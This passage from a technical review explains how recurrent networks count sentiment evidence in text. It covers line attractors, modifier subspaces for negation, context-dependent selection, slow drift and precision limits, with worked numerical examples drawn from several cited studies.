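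*Learning to Read Out* (He, Shen and colleagues, 2026) uses probes in this way to study language models during training. It calls information available if a probe can extract it from the hidden state, and natively expressed if the model's own readout ranks the correct answer higher. The paper also applies the readout from one stage of training to the hidden states from another. Given the words "The keys to the cabinet", an early version of the model Pythia-1B ranked "is" above "are". The fully trained model's readout, applied to the same hidden state, ranked "are" above "is".

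In further experiments, He and colleagues trained small models that differed only in how fast the readout learned. A faster readout closed the gap between available and expressed information sooner, with little effect on the final loss. Although these models were not recurrent classifiers and the gap appeared during training rather than within a sequence, researchers can apply the same method to a recurrent network by comparing its own readout with a probe after every token. A successful probe shows only that the state contains the information. To test whether the network uses it, a researcher has to change the state along the probe's direction and see whether the final answer changes.

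## How do word order, negation and context change what is counted?

A network that only counts words gives "not good" and "good, not" the same score, because the order of the terms doesn't affect a sum. In *How recurrent networks implement contextual processing in sentiment analysis*, Maheswaranathan and Sussillo (2020) tested networks trained on Yelp reviews after shuffling the words of each test review. The gated networks lost about 4% in accuracy, which brought them down close to a bag-of-words classifier, while the vanilla RNN lost hardly anything. The drop may overstate the value of word order, because shuffling puts "not" in front of random words, and a network that reverses those words makes mistakes that a word counter would avoid.

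A linear network cannot handle negation, because its logit is a sum of contributions that each depend only on a word and its position. Replacing a neutral word with "not" therefore changes the logit by the same amount whether the next word is "good" or "bad", but negation has to lower the logit in the first case and raise it in the second. So the effect of a word must depend on the state produced by earlier words.

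### Following "not good" through the hidden state

Two numbers are enough to do this: a running total $s$ and a modifier $m$ that changes how much the next word counts.

$$s_t = s_{t-1} + (1 + m_{t-1})\,v(x_t), \qquad m_t = 0.79\,m_{t-1} + d(x_t)$$

Here $v$ is a word's ordinary value and $d$ is its effect on the modifier. "Good" has $v = 1$ and "bad" has $v = -1$, and neither affects the modifier. "Not" has $v = 0$ and $d = -2$, and "extremely" has $v = 0$ and $d = 1$. These values are illustrative, but the factor of 0.79 corresponds to a time constant of 4.3 tokens, which Maheswaranathan and Sussillo measured in a trained network. Suppose a review has a total of 3 when "not good" arrives.

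| Token | Total $s$ | Modifier $m$ | Factor applied to the next word |
|---|---|---|---|
| (start) | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| not | 3 | −2 | −1 |
| good | 2 | −1.58 | −0.58 |
| the | 2 | −1.25 | −0.25 |
| food | 2 | −0.99 | 0.01 |

"Not" doesn't change the total, but it moves the state in the second direction, where "good" subtracts 1 instead of adding 1. As this shift fades, later words gradually regain their normal effect. In the order "good, not", the total has already risen to 4 when the network reads "not", and there is no later word for "not" to reverse.

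The states with $m = 0$ form a line attractor, which stores the total as before. For a few words after a modifier, the state depends on more than the total. Once the modifier's effect has faded, two reviews with the same modified total again have the same state.

A trained network doesn't have a separate unit for $m$, but the same effect appears in its input Jacobian, which describes how the next state responds to a word. The word "good" changes the logit by about $w \cdot J^{\text{inp}}(h^*)\,x$ at a point $h^*$ on the line attractor, and by about $w \cdot J^{\text{inp}}(h^{\text{not}})\,x$ at $h^{\text{not}}$, the state just after "not". In the two-number network, these changes are +1 and −1.

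### A toy language with two modifiers

To test whether trained networks work this way, Maheswaranathan and Sussillo invented a language in which ordinary words have values from −2 to 2. "Extremely" doubles the value of the next word, and "not" reverses the signs of the next four. They trained a GRU on random 50-word sequences to output the running total of the modified values after every word.

The trained GRU had a line attractor for the total. The modifiers "extremely" and "not" both pushed the state off the line, and it stayed off for about as long as each modifier's effect was supposed to last, which was one token for "extremely" and four for "not". A linear estimate based on the input Jacobian at the displaced state predicted the next word's effect on the output to within about 8%.

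The eigenvalues of the recurrent Jacobian matched these spans. Besides the integration mode, with an eigenvalue near 1, the linearized network had a very fast-decaying mode aligned with the state change caused by "extremely" and a pair of oscillating modes aligned with the change caused by "not". When the researchers removed the fast mode's component from the state after "extremely", the next word had its ordinary effect. Removing the oscillating pair's component likewise canceled the effect of "not", even with neutral words between "not" and "bad".

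Maheswaranathan and Sussillo do not explain why "not" uses an oscillation, but a simple calculation suggests a reason. A mode with a single real eigenvalue shrinks by the same factor at every token, so it can't stay strong for four tokens and then vanish. With an eigenvalue of 0.8, 41% of the push would remain at the fifth word. A pair of modes that also shrinks by a factor of 0.8 but rotates by 30° per token can give strengths of 0.87, 0.80, 0.55 and 0.26 for the first four words and exactly zero for the fifth. The effect then reverses slightly, so this only approximates a sharp cutoff.

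This GRU had an easier task than a review classifier, because training told it the correct total after every word.

### Finding modifiers in real reviews

Maheswaranathan and Sussillo could not list in advance which words should act as modifiers for the Yelp GRU, so they started the network at a point on the line attractor, fed it one of the 10,000 most common words, and measured how much the input Jacobian changed. Most words changed it very little. The words that changed it most included "not", "never", "very" and "definitely", and less obvious ones such as "zero", "two" and "poisoning".

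The researchers then applied PCA to the states that followed these words, leaving out the direction of the line attractor. Two components explained 96.2% of the variance, so the modifiers mostly pushed the state within a plane, which they call the modifier subspace. Negators lay on one side and intensifiers on the other. PCA on the network's ordinary states had missed this plane because those states vary much more along other directions.

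A modifier's push faded with an average time constant of 2.6 tokens along the first component and 4.3 along the second. After ten tokens, about 2% of the push would remain along the first and 10% along the second. These figures suggest that a modifier mainly affects the next few words, although Maheswaranathan and Sussillo describe the effects as lasting for tens of tokens.

To see what the plane does, they calculated how each modifier changed the immediate effect of 100 positive and 100 negative words on the logit. "The" changed almost nothing. "Extremely" strengthened both groups, and "not" made positive words more negative and negative words more positive. Some effects were specific to particular words. "Stars" responded only to the faster component, and "zero" and "five" pushed the state only along that component. That makes sense for phrases like "five stars", where the number matters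 only to the next word.

These measurements use the readout vector, so they show the immediate change in the logit. The lasting change in the total depends on the left eigenvector of the integration mode, and the two changes can differ because part of each word's effect on the logit fades.

A direct test removed the modifier directions from the hidden state after every word while the network read intact reviews. With three directions removed, the network no longer distinguished "not awesome" from "awesome", though it still added up ordinary words. Its test accuracy fell about as much as it did with shuffled text, while removing three random directions had a negligible effect. This is better evidence than shuffling because the words stayed in their normal order and only the network's use of them changed.

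The LSTM had a similar modifier plane, and the UGRNN gave similar results. The vanilla RNN had no clear modifier subspace and gave "awful" and "not awful" nearly the same score. Maheswaranathan and Sussillo attribute this to the difficulty of training vanilla RNNs, which could in principle use the same mechanism.

### How much accuracy the modifiers account for

If modifiers explain most of the GRU's advantage over word counting, adding them to a bag-of-words classifier should recover most of that advantage. A preliminary result suggested that a few extra terms would be enough. Maheswaranathan and Sussillo approximated the input Jacobian after a modifier as

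$$J^{\text{inp}}(h^{\text{mod}}) \approx J^{\text{inp}}(h^*) + \sum_{p=1}^{P} \big((h^{\text{mod}} - h^*)\cdot m^p\big)\,A^p$$

Each dot product measures how far the modifier has pushed the state in direction $m^p$, and the fixed matrix $A^p$ describes how a push in that direction changes how the network processes words. One term captured 83% of the variation across modifiers, two captured 96% and three captured 98%.

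The researchers built the same structure into classifiers without a recurrent network. Each of 400 modifier words triggered an effect that decayed exponentially. In the simpler version, the effect multiplied the next words' ordinary weights. In the fuller version, each word had three additional weights used only after a modifier, so "five" could affect "stars" without affecting "food". They also tried giving extra weight to words near the start and end of a review. The last column below is calculated from the Yelp accuracies.

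| Classifier | IMDB | Yelp | Share of the Yelp gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bag-of-words | 89.47% | 93.57% | 0% |
| With start and end effects | 89.60% | 94.37% | 35% |
| With modifiers, ordinary weights | 89.90% | 94.76% | 52% |
| With modifiers, additional weights | 90.68% | 95.40% | 81% |
| With modifiers and start and end effects | 90.75% | 95.63% | 91% |
| GRU | 89.63% | 95.84% | 100% |

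Accounting for modifiers alone therefore closes about four fifths of the gap on Yelp. On IMDB, the best of these classifiers beat the GRU by more than a percentage point, but an LSTM did better still, with 91.59%. Unlike the IMDB networks in the 2019 study, that LSTM was well ahead of bag-of-words. The modifier classifier closed about 60% of that lead, so factors other than modifiers may matter more on IMDB than on Yelp.

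The removal test supports the same explanation for Yelp, because it shows that the GRU needs its modifier directions to beat a word counter.

Sun and Lu (2022), in *Implicit N-grams Induced by Recurrence*, describe the interaction between neighboring words differently. They expand the update function around a hidden state of zero, which gives $h_t \approx g(x_t) + A(x_t)\,h_{t-1}$, where $g$ is a vector and $A$ a matrix that both depend on the current word. After "not good", starting from zero, the hidden state is

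$$g(\text{good}) + A(\text{good})\,g(\text{not})$$

The first term comes from "good" alone and the second from the pair "not good". A longer text gives one term for every run of words ending at the current position. This account and the modifier account describe the same interaction between the state and the incoming word. Here, "good" changes what "not" left in the state, while in the modifier account, "not" changes the effect of "good".

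Sun and Lu tested 73 positive and 47 negative adjectives on networks trained on film-review sentences. In GRUs and LSTMs, the term for "not" plus an adjective usually had the opposite sign from the adjective's own term. A model that used the vanilla RNN's simpler form of $A$ failed to reverse negative adjectives. Trained directly, the simplified GRU formula reached 89.6% accuracy on IMDB, compared with 87.2% for the full GRU. Keeping only the term for the entire text reduced accuracy to 50.2%, no better than guessing. So classifying long reviews still requires summing over many short stretches of text, even when the model can represent negation.

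### Extra weight for the first and last words

The Yelp GRU also gave more weight to the first few words of a review, because its starting state, learned in training, lay far from the line attractor and acted much like the word "extremely". When Maheswaranathan and Sussillo removed the part of the starting state that had this effect, the network got 68 more test reviews wrong, or 0.17% of the test set.

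The last words of a review counted more for a different reason. A word such as "awesome" changed the logit strongly at first, and the change shrank over about 50 tokens to the lasting amount stored on the line. Two modes with time constants of about 7 and 20 tokens produced this temporary boost. The last words still had the boost when the network gave its answer. Such a boost could make a network as sensitive to added final words as Donnelly and Roegiest found, although they studied a different network.

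Adding 50 blank tokens to each review let the boost fade before the readout, and the network then got 20 more test reviews wrong. That is 0.05% of the test set and could be chance if the padding changed a few hundred answers in both directions. The network also got about 1,000 more training reviews wrong, a larger share at 0.2%.

### A cue that decides which evidence counts

A modifier changes the effect of the next few words, but in other tasks a cue determines what counts for the whole sequence. In *Context-dependent computation by recurrent dynamics in prefrontal cortex* (Mante, Sussillo and colleagues, 2013), two monkeys watched moving colored dots and reported either the main direction of motion or the main color, depending on a cue. Both kinds of evidence were always on the screen. The researchers also trained a recurrent network on a similar task, with noisy inputs for motion and color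 and another input for the cue. The network had to output +1 or −1 at the end of each trial.

An obvious solution would be to block the irrelevant input before it reaches the network's stored total. In the recordings from the monkeys' prefrontal cortex, however, strong irrelevant motion shifted the neural activity more than moderate relevant motion did, yet it had almost no effect on the monkeys' choices. The trained network also let both inputs in at full strength. (The color signals in one monkey were less clear and could have fit early blocking.)

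Like the networks that Smith and colleagues later trained, this one had a line attractor for each cue, and the cue changed the selection vector (the left eigenvector of the integration mode). The two-unit network from before can show how this works if the color cue flips the sign of one entry in its recurrent Jacobian:

$$J_{\text{motion}} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.5 \\ 0 & 0.5 \end{pmatrix} \qquad J_{\text{color}} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & -0.5 \\ 0 & 0.5 \end{pmatrix}$$

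Suppose a motion pulse pushes the state by (1, 1) and a color pulse pushes it by (1, −1). The horizontal axis is a line attractor under both cues, but the selection vector is (1, 1) under the motion cue and (1, −1) under the color cue.

With the motion cue, the motion pulse takes the state from (1, 1) to (1.5, 0.5), then (1.75, 0.25), and it settles at (2, 0), so the total has risen by 2. With the color cue, the state also starts at (1, 1), but the same pulse is followed by movement to (0.5, 0.5), then (0.25, 0.25), and back to zero. The pulse at first moved the state by 1 along the line, and the network's dynamics then undid that movement. Mante and colleagues saw this in their trained network. Pulses of both inputs moved the state along the line, and the dynamics afterward determined which input the network kept.

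The state can reflect the irrelevant input for as long as that input lasts. If motion pushes the state by (1, 1) at every step under the color cue, the state in the example approaches (2, 2). A decoder fitted to the second unit could recover the strength of the motion, but the dot product of (1, 1) with the selection vector is zero, so motion adds nothing to the total. When the input stops, the state returns to where it started. Under the motion cue, the same input would eventually raise the first unit by 2 at every step.

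### Several mechanisms for the same behavior

The cue could also change the input's push and leave the selection vector alone. Pagan, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Individual variability of neural computations underlying flexible decisions*, worked out the possibilities for networks whose line attractors point the same way under both cues. The lasting effect of a pulse is $s \cdot i$, where $s$ is the selection vector and $i$ is the push from the input. If a bar means the average over the two contexts and $\Delta$ means the value in the relevant context minus the value in the irrelevant one, then

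$$\Delta(s \cdot i) = \bar{s}\cdot\Delta i_{\perp} + \bar{s}\cdot\Delta i_{\parallel} + \Delta s\cdot\bar{i}$$

The change in the push has one part perpendicular to the line attractor and one parallel to it. In the two-unit example, all three mechanisms can make a motion pulse count for 2 when relevant and 0 when not. When motion is relevant, the push and the selection vector are both (1, 1) in every row below.

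| What the cue changes | Push when irrelevant | Selection vector when irrelevant | Immediate difference along the line | Final difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selection vector | (1, 1) | (1, −1) | 0 | 2 |
| Push, perpendicular to the line | (1, −1) | (1, 1) | 0 | 2 |
| Push, parallel to the line | (−1, 1) | (1, 1) | 2 | 2 |

Pagan and colleagues trained 1,000 networks on the task, and most relied mainly on changes in the selection vector, as Mante and colleagues had concluded. But Pagan's group could also construct networks that used any mixture of the three mechanisms, which showed that ordinary training had found only a small range of the possible solutions. The constructed networks produced similar average trajectories, so the curved paths in the monkey data, which had seemed to favor the selection vector, also fit the other mechanisms.

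The timing of the response to a single pulse can separate some of the mechanisms, because only a parallel change in the push affects the response immediately. Pagan and colleagues measured this timing in seven rats that judged either the location or the pitch of a series of clicks. It varied from rat to rat, and even between location and pitch in the same rat. It also predicted how much the cue altered the weight of late clicks in a rat's choices, with a correlation of −0.73 between the neural and behavioral measures. The recordings could not distinguish a changed selection vector from a perpendicular change in the push. Soldado-Magraner, Mante and Sahani (2024), in *Inferring context-dependent computations through linear approximations of prefrontal cortex dynamics*, found a similar ambiguity in monkey recordings, which a model with changing recurrent dynamics and one with changing inputs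 fit equally well.

Network structure limits the choice of mechanism. The rank of the recurrent weight matrix is the number of independent patterns needed to build it. *Linking connectivity, dynamics and computations in low-rank recurrent neural networks* (2017) solved the task with a rank-two network and a single fixed readout. Zhang, Feng and Min (2025), in *Elucidating the selection mechanisms in context-dependent computation through low-rank neural network modeling*, showed that a rank-one network is enough, but that such networks can only change the push from the input. They then built a rank-three network that changed only the selection vector.

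These labels depend partly on where the analysis measures the state. In a rank-one network, the lasting effect of an input is proportional to $\sum_k n_k g_k I_k$, where $I_k$ is the input's weight to unit $k$, $n_k$ is that unit's weight in the recurrent pattern, and $g_k$ is the slope of the unit's response curve, which the cue can change. The product is the same wherever the state is measured, but $g_k$ counts as part of the input if the analysis uses the units' outputs, and as part of the selection vector if it uses the signals before the response curve, as Mante and colleagues did in 2013. Pagan and colleagues point out that the 2013 analysis therefore could not have detected a change in the input, and they used the units' outputs instead.

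### A reduced model without a line attractor

Marraffa, Krause and colleagues (2025), in *Data-Driven Reduced Modeling of Recurrent Neural Networks*, question the line attractor itself. They took a 100-unit network trained on the motion and color task and fitted a one-dimensional equation to its slowest movements:

$$\frac{d\eta}{dt} = a_1\eta + a_2\eta^2 + \dots + a_5\eta^5$$

Here $\eta$ is the position along a curve that attracts nearby states, and the coefficients depend on the input. When the motion and color inputs are off, the middle of the curve has one stable point, and the state drifts toward it so slowly that the region around it looks like a line of fixed points. When an input is on, the curve has two stable points, one for each choice, and an unstable point between them. The relevant input moves the unstable point so the starting state falls on the side that leads to the correct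 choice.

The equation reproduced the full network's paths with an average error of about 3% while an input was on. It also covers the whole curve, not just the area near one point. In one case, the input pushed the state along the curve toward the wrong choice, but the state still reached the correct one because it started on the correct side of the unstable point.

Marraffa and colleagues derived this picture mainly for constant inputs with small noise. That suits a trial in which the motion has one average direction. In a review, each word is present for only one step and the next may favor the other class, so the stable and unstable points would shift with every token. The state would never have time to settle at any of them, and what the network keeps from each word would still depend on how slowly the state drifts between words.

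## How long a sequence can the hidden state keep count of?

Three things limit how long a hidden state can keep an accurate count. Old evidence fades, small errors in the weights make the stored total drift, and a state with bounded entries has to fit more possible totals into the same space as the sequence grows. The drift from one word to the next hardly matters in a short request, but over a long review it can change the predicted class.

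### Early words fade

Maheswaranathan and colleagues analyzed an LSTM trained on Yelp reviews. Its slowest mode has a time constant of about 1,000 tokens and retains 84% of the first word's contribution by the end of an average-length review. The next two modes have time constants of about 100 tokens and retain only 17%.

The position of the evidence determines whether this changes the decision. Suppose a 175-word review opens with six positive words, ends with two negative ones and is neutral in between. Each of these eight words shifts the log-odds by 1.39, as "great" did in the earlier example. The numbers below come from the decay formula for a network with a single integration mode, not from a trained network.

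| Time constant (tokens) | Six positive words count as | Two negative words count as | Total | Probability of positive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No forgetting | 6 | 2 | +4 | 0.996 |
| 1,000 | 5.05 | 2.00 | +3.06 | 0.99 |
| 100 | 1.08 | 1.99 | −0.91 | 0.22 |

With the shorter time constant, the network classifies the review as negative even though positive words outnumber negative ones three to one. In general, $n$ late words outweigh $m$ early words of the opposite sentiment once the gap between them exceeds $\tau \ln(m/n)$ tokens. For six early words and two late ones, that gap is 110 tokens if the time constant $\tau$ is 100, and about 1,100 tokens if it is 1,000.

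The Yelp LSTM has modes of both kinds, so its behavior should fall in between. If a new word contributed equally to the logit through a slow mode and a faster one, the six early words would count as 3.07 against 1.99, and the classification would still be positive.

Forgetting does much less harm when the evidence is spread evenly through the text, because old positive and negative words fade alike. This shrinks the total but tends to leave its sign unchanged. The network still loses some evidence. If each word has weight $w$ and the words are independent, the weighted total is as reliable as an equally weighted total of $(\sum w)^2 / \sum w^2$ words. For a 175-word review, that is 141 words with a time constant of 100 and almost all 175 with a time constant of 1,000. A network with the shorter time constant could therefore do well on most reviews and still fail on those that open with a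 verdict and close with a minor complaint.

In networks with more than two classes, Aitken and colleagues found integration modes with time constants comparable to the mean document length, which was 35 words for AG News and 143 for their version of the Yelp data. If the time constant equals the length of the text, the first word keeps only 37% of its weight, so the last word counts 2.7 times as much. A time constant comparable to the document length is therefore fairly weak evidence that the network treats early and late words equally.

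With more than two classes, unlike with two, the state can change direction as it shrinks if the integration modes fade at different rates. The earlier phrase with five evid₁, three evid₂ and one evid₃ put the state at (−1.73, 3) in the plane. If 175 neutral words follow, and the time constant is 1,000 in the horizontal direction and 100 in the vertical direction, the state moves to (−1.45, 0.52). The logit of class 1 is then 0.52 and that of class 2 is 1.00, so the network switches to class 2 without any new evidence. If both directions faded at the same rate, class 1 would stay ahead.

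The eigenvalue can also be slightly too large. At 1.01 instead of 0.99, the first word's contribution would grow 5.7-fold over 175 tokens, and early evidence would dominate.

### Almost any change in the weights breaks an exact line

A line attractor holds its total indefinitely only if every point on it is an exact fixed point. This requires an exact balance among the weights, and almost any small change to them upsets it. Neuroscientists call this the fine-tuning problem, and it raises the question of how gradient descent, which changes the weights a little at every step, could produce a line attractor.

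Ságodi, Martín-Sánchez and colleagues (2024), in *Back to the Continuous Attractor*, illustrate the problem with two units that inhibit each other:

$$\dot{x}_1 = -x_1 + [1 - x_2]_+ \qquad \dot{x}_2 = -x_2 + [1 - x_1]_+$$

The dot stands for the rate of change over time, and $[\cdot]_+$ replaces negative numbers with zero. Both rates are zero wherever $x_1 + x_2 = 1$ and neither unit is negative, so every point on that segment is a fixed point. A state off the segment quickly returns to it. The difference $x_1 - x_2$ can store the lead of one class over another.

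The next table shows what three changes of 1% do to this network, calculated from the equations.

| Change | Effect on the stored lead | Where the state finally settles |
|---|---|---|
| Both inhibitory weights from −1 to −0.99 | Shrinks by 1% per unit of time | In the middle |
| Both inhibitory weights from −1 to −1.01 | Grows by 1% per unit of time | At whichever end is closer |
| Bias of unit 1 from 1 to 1.01 | Rises by 0.01 per unit of time | At the end for class 1 |

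The first change produces ordinary forgetting, with a time constant of 100. The second amplifies small leads, so a lead of 0.1 grows to nearly the maximum of 1 in about 230 units of time. The third is the worst for a classifier, because a tie turns into a full lead for class 1 in about 100 units of time, even without any evidence.

In all three cases, though, the network behaves much like the original for a while. The state returns quickly to a segment close to the old one and drifts along it far more slowly. After the first change, for example, the new segment is $x_1 + x_2 = 1.005$, and a displacement off it decays about 200 times as fast as one along it.

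Ságodi and colleagues use a theorem by the mathematician Neil Fenichel to show that this happens in general. They describe the changed network by its position along the old set of fixed points, $y$, and its displacement away from that set, $z$:

$$\dot{y} = \epsilon\, g(y, z, \epsilon) \qquad \dot{z} = h(y, z, \epsilon)$$

Here $\epsilon$ is the size of the change, and $g$ and $h$ are smooth functions. When $\epsilon$ is zero, $y$ doesn't move and the memory is perfect. The theorem requires the original set to be connected and bounded, and to attract nearby states at rates clearly above zero. If $\epsilon$ is small enough, a slow manifold with the same shape exists close to the original set and still attracts nearby states. It may have few fixed points or none, but states drift along it slowly, at a speed proportional to $\epsilon$.

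They also prove that, conversely, if the state never drifts along a slow manifold faster than some speed $v$, changing the dynamics by at most $v$ turns the manifold into an exact continuous attractor (a line, ring or sheet of fixed points that attracts nearby states). The maximum drift speed therefore measures how far a trained network is from an ideal one. This also answers the question about training, since gradient descent only has to get close to an exact attractor.

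### What slow drift does to a decision

The same speed limits the memory error, since the distance a state can drift is at most its maximum speed multiplied by the elapsed time:

$$\text{average error after time } t \;\le\; t \, v_{\max}$$

In the first row of the table, the lead changes by at most about 0.01 per unit of time, so the bound on the error is about 0.1 after 10 units. The average error over all starting leads is about half that. After 1,000 units the bound is about 10, which is uninformative because the error can never exceed the length of the segment.

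Evidence words are a convenient unit for measuring a classifier's drift. A lead of one word is certain to last through 175 neutral tokens if the drift always stays below 1/175, or about 0.006 words per token. This limit is stricter than necessary, because only drift across a decision boundary changes the answer. With a time constant of 1,000, for example, a lead of 100 words shrinks by 0.1 words per token, which is above the limit, but a lead of one word shrinks by only 0.001. Drift far from the boundary matters when later evidence brings the state back toward it, as in the review with six positive and two negative words.

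Mo (2026), in *Symmetry, Defects, and Diffusion in Continuous-Memory Recurrent Networks*, works out which errors in the weights do the most damage. The analysis applies directly to networks that update in discrete steps, as text classifiers do. An error that acts along the memory direction itself changes the eigenvalue in proportion to its size. Other errors leak part of the total into a fast-fading direction and then back again, and their effect is proportional to the product of the two leaks. These two recurrent Jacobians show the difference:

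$$\begin{pmatrix} 0.99 & 0 \\ 0 & 0.5 \end{pmatrix} \qquad \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.01 \\ -0.01 & 0.5 \end{pmatrix}$$

Both differ from a perfect integrator by errors of 0.01, but the first has a time constant of about 100 tokens, while the second has a largest eigenvalue of 0.9998 and a time constant of about 5,000 tokens. Mo's experiments on six coupled model systems and six learned networks agreed with the theory. The change in the decay rate grew in proportion to direct errors and with the square of leaks. So training has to precisely balance only a few combinations of a network's thousands of weights, one for each independent total that the network stores.

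Mo also points out that decay rates can't reveal a steady drift. In the third row of the table, the eigenvalues along the segment are the same as in the perfect network, so an analysis of time constants would find no forgetting even though the total keeps moving. The search for approximate fixed points catches this error because it measures how far the state moves in one step. Reports of long time constants are therefore more convincing when they also give the drift speed.

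### Slow rings in trained networks

Ságodi and colleagues trained vanilla RNNs, GRUs and LSTMs to remember an angle. In one task, the network added up a changing rotation speed over 256 steps. In the other, it received a target direction and output it after a delay of 50 to 400 steps, in trials of 512 steps. They trained ten networks for each design and size, with up to 256 units, and added random noise to the hidden states during training. Angles wrap around, so a continuous memory for them should form a ring.

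The networks that learned the tasks had slow manifolds of the expected shape, but not exact rings of fixed points. Most often, the ring contained stable points separated by saddles, and the state drifted slowly from the saddles toward the stable points. Less often, the state kept circulating slowly. The number of fixed points varied widely among networks that performed about equally well.

At the training length of 256 steps, the maximum drift speed bounded the average error, as the theory predicts. After a very long time, each state had settled at a stable fixed point, which in effect rounded the angle. The error then depended instead on the number of fixed points, and was roughly inversely proportional to it. Two networks could therefore be equally accurate during training but differ greatly in accuracy later.

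Rounding would affect a running count in the same way. Suppose a two-class network had stable points at leads of −8, −4, 0, 4 and 8 words, with unstable points halfway between. After enough neutral words, a lead of three would drift to four, leaving the predicted class unchanged, but a lead of one would drift to zero, a tie. In a short text the state would barely drift, so rounding would not matter.

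The theory may not carry over to text classifiers. Unlike a ring, the segments and triangles that store class evidence have edges, where Fenichel's theorem allows states to leave the slow manifold. The most one-sided texts put the state at these edges. The theorem also works best with a wide gap between slow and fast modes. In the Yelp LSTM, the slowest mode is only about ten times slower than the next two, so all three may form a better slow manifold than the line alone.

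### Dividing by the total activity

Networks can also be designed to form slow manifolds more reliably. Gu, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Divisive Normalization Shapes Low-Rank Slow Manifolds for Continuous Working Memory*, borrow a mechanism from the brain's cortex, where the response of one neuron is divided by the combined activity of others. Their network has a population $R$ that stores the memory and a population $G$ that tracks the activity of $R$:

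$$\tau_R \dot{R} = -R + \frac{J f(R) + I}{\eta + G} \qquad \tau_G \dot{G} = -G + W f(R)$$

$J$ and $W$ are matrices of positive weights, $f$ is the activation function, $I$ is the input, and $\eta$ is a positive constant that prevents division by zero. The constants $\tau_R$ and $\tau_G$ set how quickly each population responds. When a disturbance raises the overall activity, $G$ rises and scales down the drive to $R$. Gu and colleagues argue that this helps training separate slow directions from fast ones, although their derivation leaves out the feedback through $G$ for simplicity.

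They trained the network on the same two angle tasks. About 90% of the dividing networks formed a reliable ring, compared with fewer than half of the GRUs and LSTMs. A ring counted as reliable if slow points covered at least a quarter of the possible angles, which is a lenient standard. On the task that required adding up rotations, the GRUs and LSTMs mostly had alternating stable points and saddles, and their maximum drift speed was higher. They failed to learn the delay task at any of the three learning rates tried.

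Gu and colleagues describe the GRU and LSTM rings as "shattered" into discrete points. Ságodi and colleagues found similar points in their own GRUs and LSTMs but classed these networks as approximate continuous attractors because the drift between the points was slow. The two groups therefore disagree more about terminology than about what gated networks contain, and the terminology matters less for keeping count than the speed of the drift.

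The benefit of division was also clearer in the dynamics than in the accuracy. When Gu and colleagues replaced division with subtraction, the rings broke into discrete points on the rotation task, but test errors were about the same or slightly lower. On the delay task, where no input arrived while the network held the angle, subtraction worked just as well and gave a nearly continuous ring. Text classification is closer to the rotation task because new evidence keeps arriving.

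However, nothing corrects small random displacements along a smooth ring, so noise gradually moves the stored value away from the correct one. When Gu and colleagues ran the rotation task for about 2,000 steps, the dividing network's error kept growing, while stable points limited the error in the other networks. A network that stores a count faces the same trade-off, since stable points protect large leads from noise but erase small ones. None of these experiments used text, so it is unknown whether division would help a recurrent classifier.

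### Fitting more totals into the same space

Even a network with perfect memory must represent different totals with distinguishable hidden states. A phrase of finite length can reach only a finite number of scores, which can be counted exactly in the toy language. The counts below, and the estimates based on them, are calculations, not findings by Aitken and colleagues.

A score vector in this language is a list of $N$ counts that add up to at most $L$, the length of the phrase, with neutral words making up the rest. There are $\binom{L+N}{N}$ such lists. Many of them share a relative score, but each relative score has exactly one score vector whose lowest count is zero, so it is enough to count those. In the other score vectors, every class has at least one evidence word. Removing one word of each kind leaves a phrase of $L - N$ words, so there are $\binom{L}{N}$ of these vectors. The number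 of relative scores is therefore

$$\binom{L+N}{N} - \binom{L}{N}$$

For the earlier ten-word, three-class phrases, this gives 286 − 120 = 166. For two classes, the formula simplifies to $2L + 1$, one for each possible lead from $-L$ to $L$.

| Words in the phrase | Relative scores, 2 classes | 3 classes | 4 classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 21 | 166 | 791 |
| 175 | 351 | 46,201 | 3,603,951 |
| 1,000 | 2,001 | 1,501,501 | 667,669,001 |

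These numbers are small compared with what a hidden state can hold. Sixteen bits are enough to distinguish 46,201 relative scores, and a single unit usually has 32 bits. But a linear readout works only if the hidden state encodes the total as a position rather than in an arbitrary code, with larger leads farther from the decision boundary.

In the hand-built network, the region of possible states grows with the length of the phrase, and neighboring totals stay the same distance apart. A GRU's state is bounded, so its region can't keep growing. If one unit stores every possible lead in a phrase of $L$ words, from $-L$ to $L$, at equal intervals between −1 and 1, neighboring leads are at most $1/L$ apart, which is 0.1 for ten words and about 0.006 for 175. With more classes there are more totals but also more directions to store them in, so the spacing still shrinks in proportion to $1/L$.

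Using many units makes it easier to keep count despite noise. If all 128 units of a GRU use their full range, the line from one extreme to the other is 22.6 long, and neighboring leads are $11.3/L$ apart for a phrase of $L$ words. Suppose the final state contains independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 in each unit, the amount that Ságodi and colleagues added at every step in their vanilla RNNs. With ten-word phrases, a lead of one word is 11 standard deviations from the boundary, so the noise almost never changes the answer. With 175-word phrases, the same lead is 0.65 standard deviations from the boundary, and the answer is wrong about 26% of the time. If noise enters at every token and the line preserves it along with the evidence, the standard deviation after 175 tokens is 1.3, equivalent to about 20 words of evidence.

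The readout also affects how much of the noise reaches the answer. Mo shows that, when noise is equally strong in every direction, reading the position by least squares gives the smallest error. For networks that stored two angles, penalizing noise in the decoded angles during training improved memory after 256 noisy steps in all 20 paired runs, with almost no loss of accuracy when there was no noise. Training with noisy states also improved memory under noise, but it made the networks less accurate without noise.

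A text classifier normally runs without added noise, but other small disturbances can also cause errors in the count. Neutral words cause small deflections that are close to zero only on average. If each one pushes the total by 0.1 evidence words in a random direction, the typical error after 175 words is 1.3 words. Slow drift also causes a larger counting error when totals are stored closer together. If drift stayed just below the threshold that Maheswaranathan and colleagues set for approximate fixed points, and always went in the same direction, it could move a typical unit by 0.0175 over 175 tokens. In a unit that stored 351 leads between −1 and 1, that equals about three words. The actual drift may be much smaller, but meeting the threshold doesn't by itself guarantee an exact count.

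Numerical precision also limits how long a sequence the hidden state can count. A computer rounds every stored number, so adding too small a step to a larger value leaves that value unchanged. The table gives the phrase length $L$ beyond which this can happen when a step of $1/L$ is added to a unit with a value near 1.

| Number format | Gap between stored values just below 1 | Steps can vanish beyond |
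|---|---|---|
| bfloat16 (16 bits) | 0.0039 | 512 words |
| float16 (16 bits) | 0.00049 | 4,096 words |
| float32 (32 bits) | 0.00000006 | about 34 million words |

Rounding does not matter for reviews if the network uses 32-bit numbers. With 16-bit numbers it could matter for long documents, although if the network spreads the total over many units, some steps lost in one unit would be kept in others. Low precision also limits how slowly a unit can forget. The largest bfloat16 value below 1 is about 0.996, so a constant gate either keeps the stored value completely or forgets it with a time constant of at most about 255 tokens.

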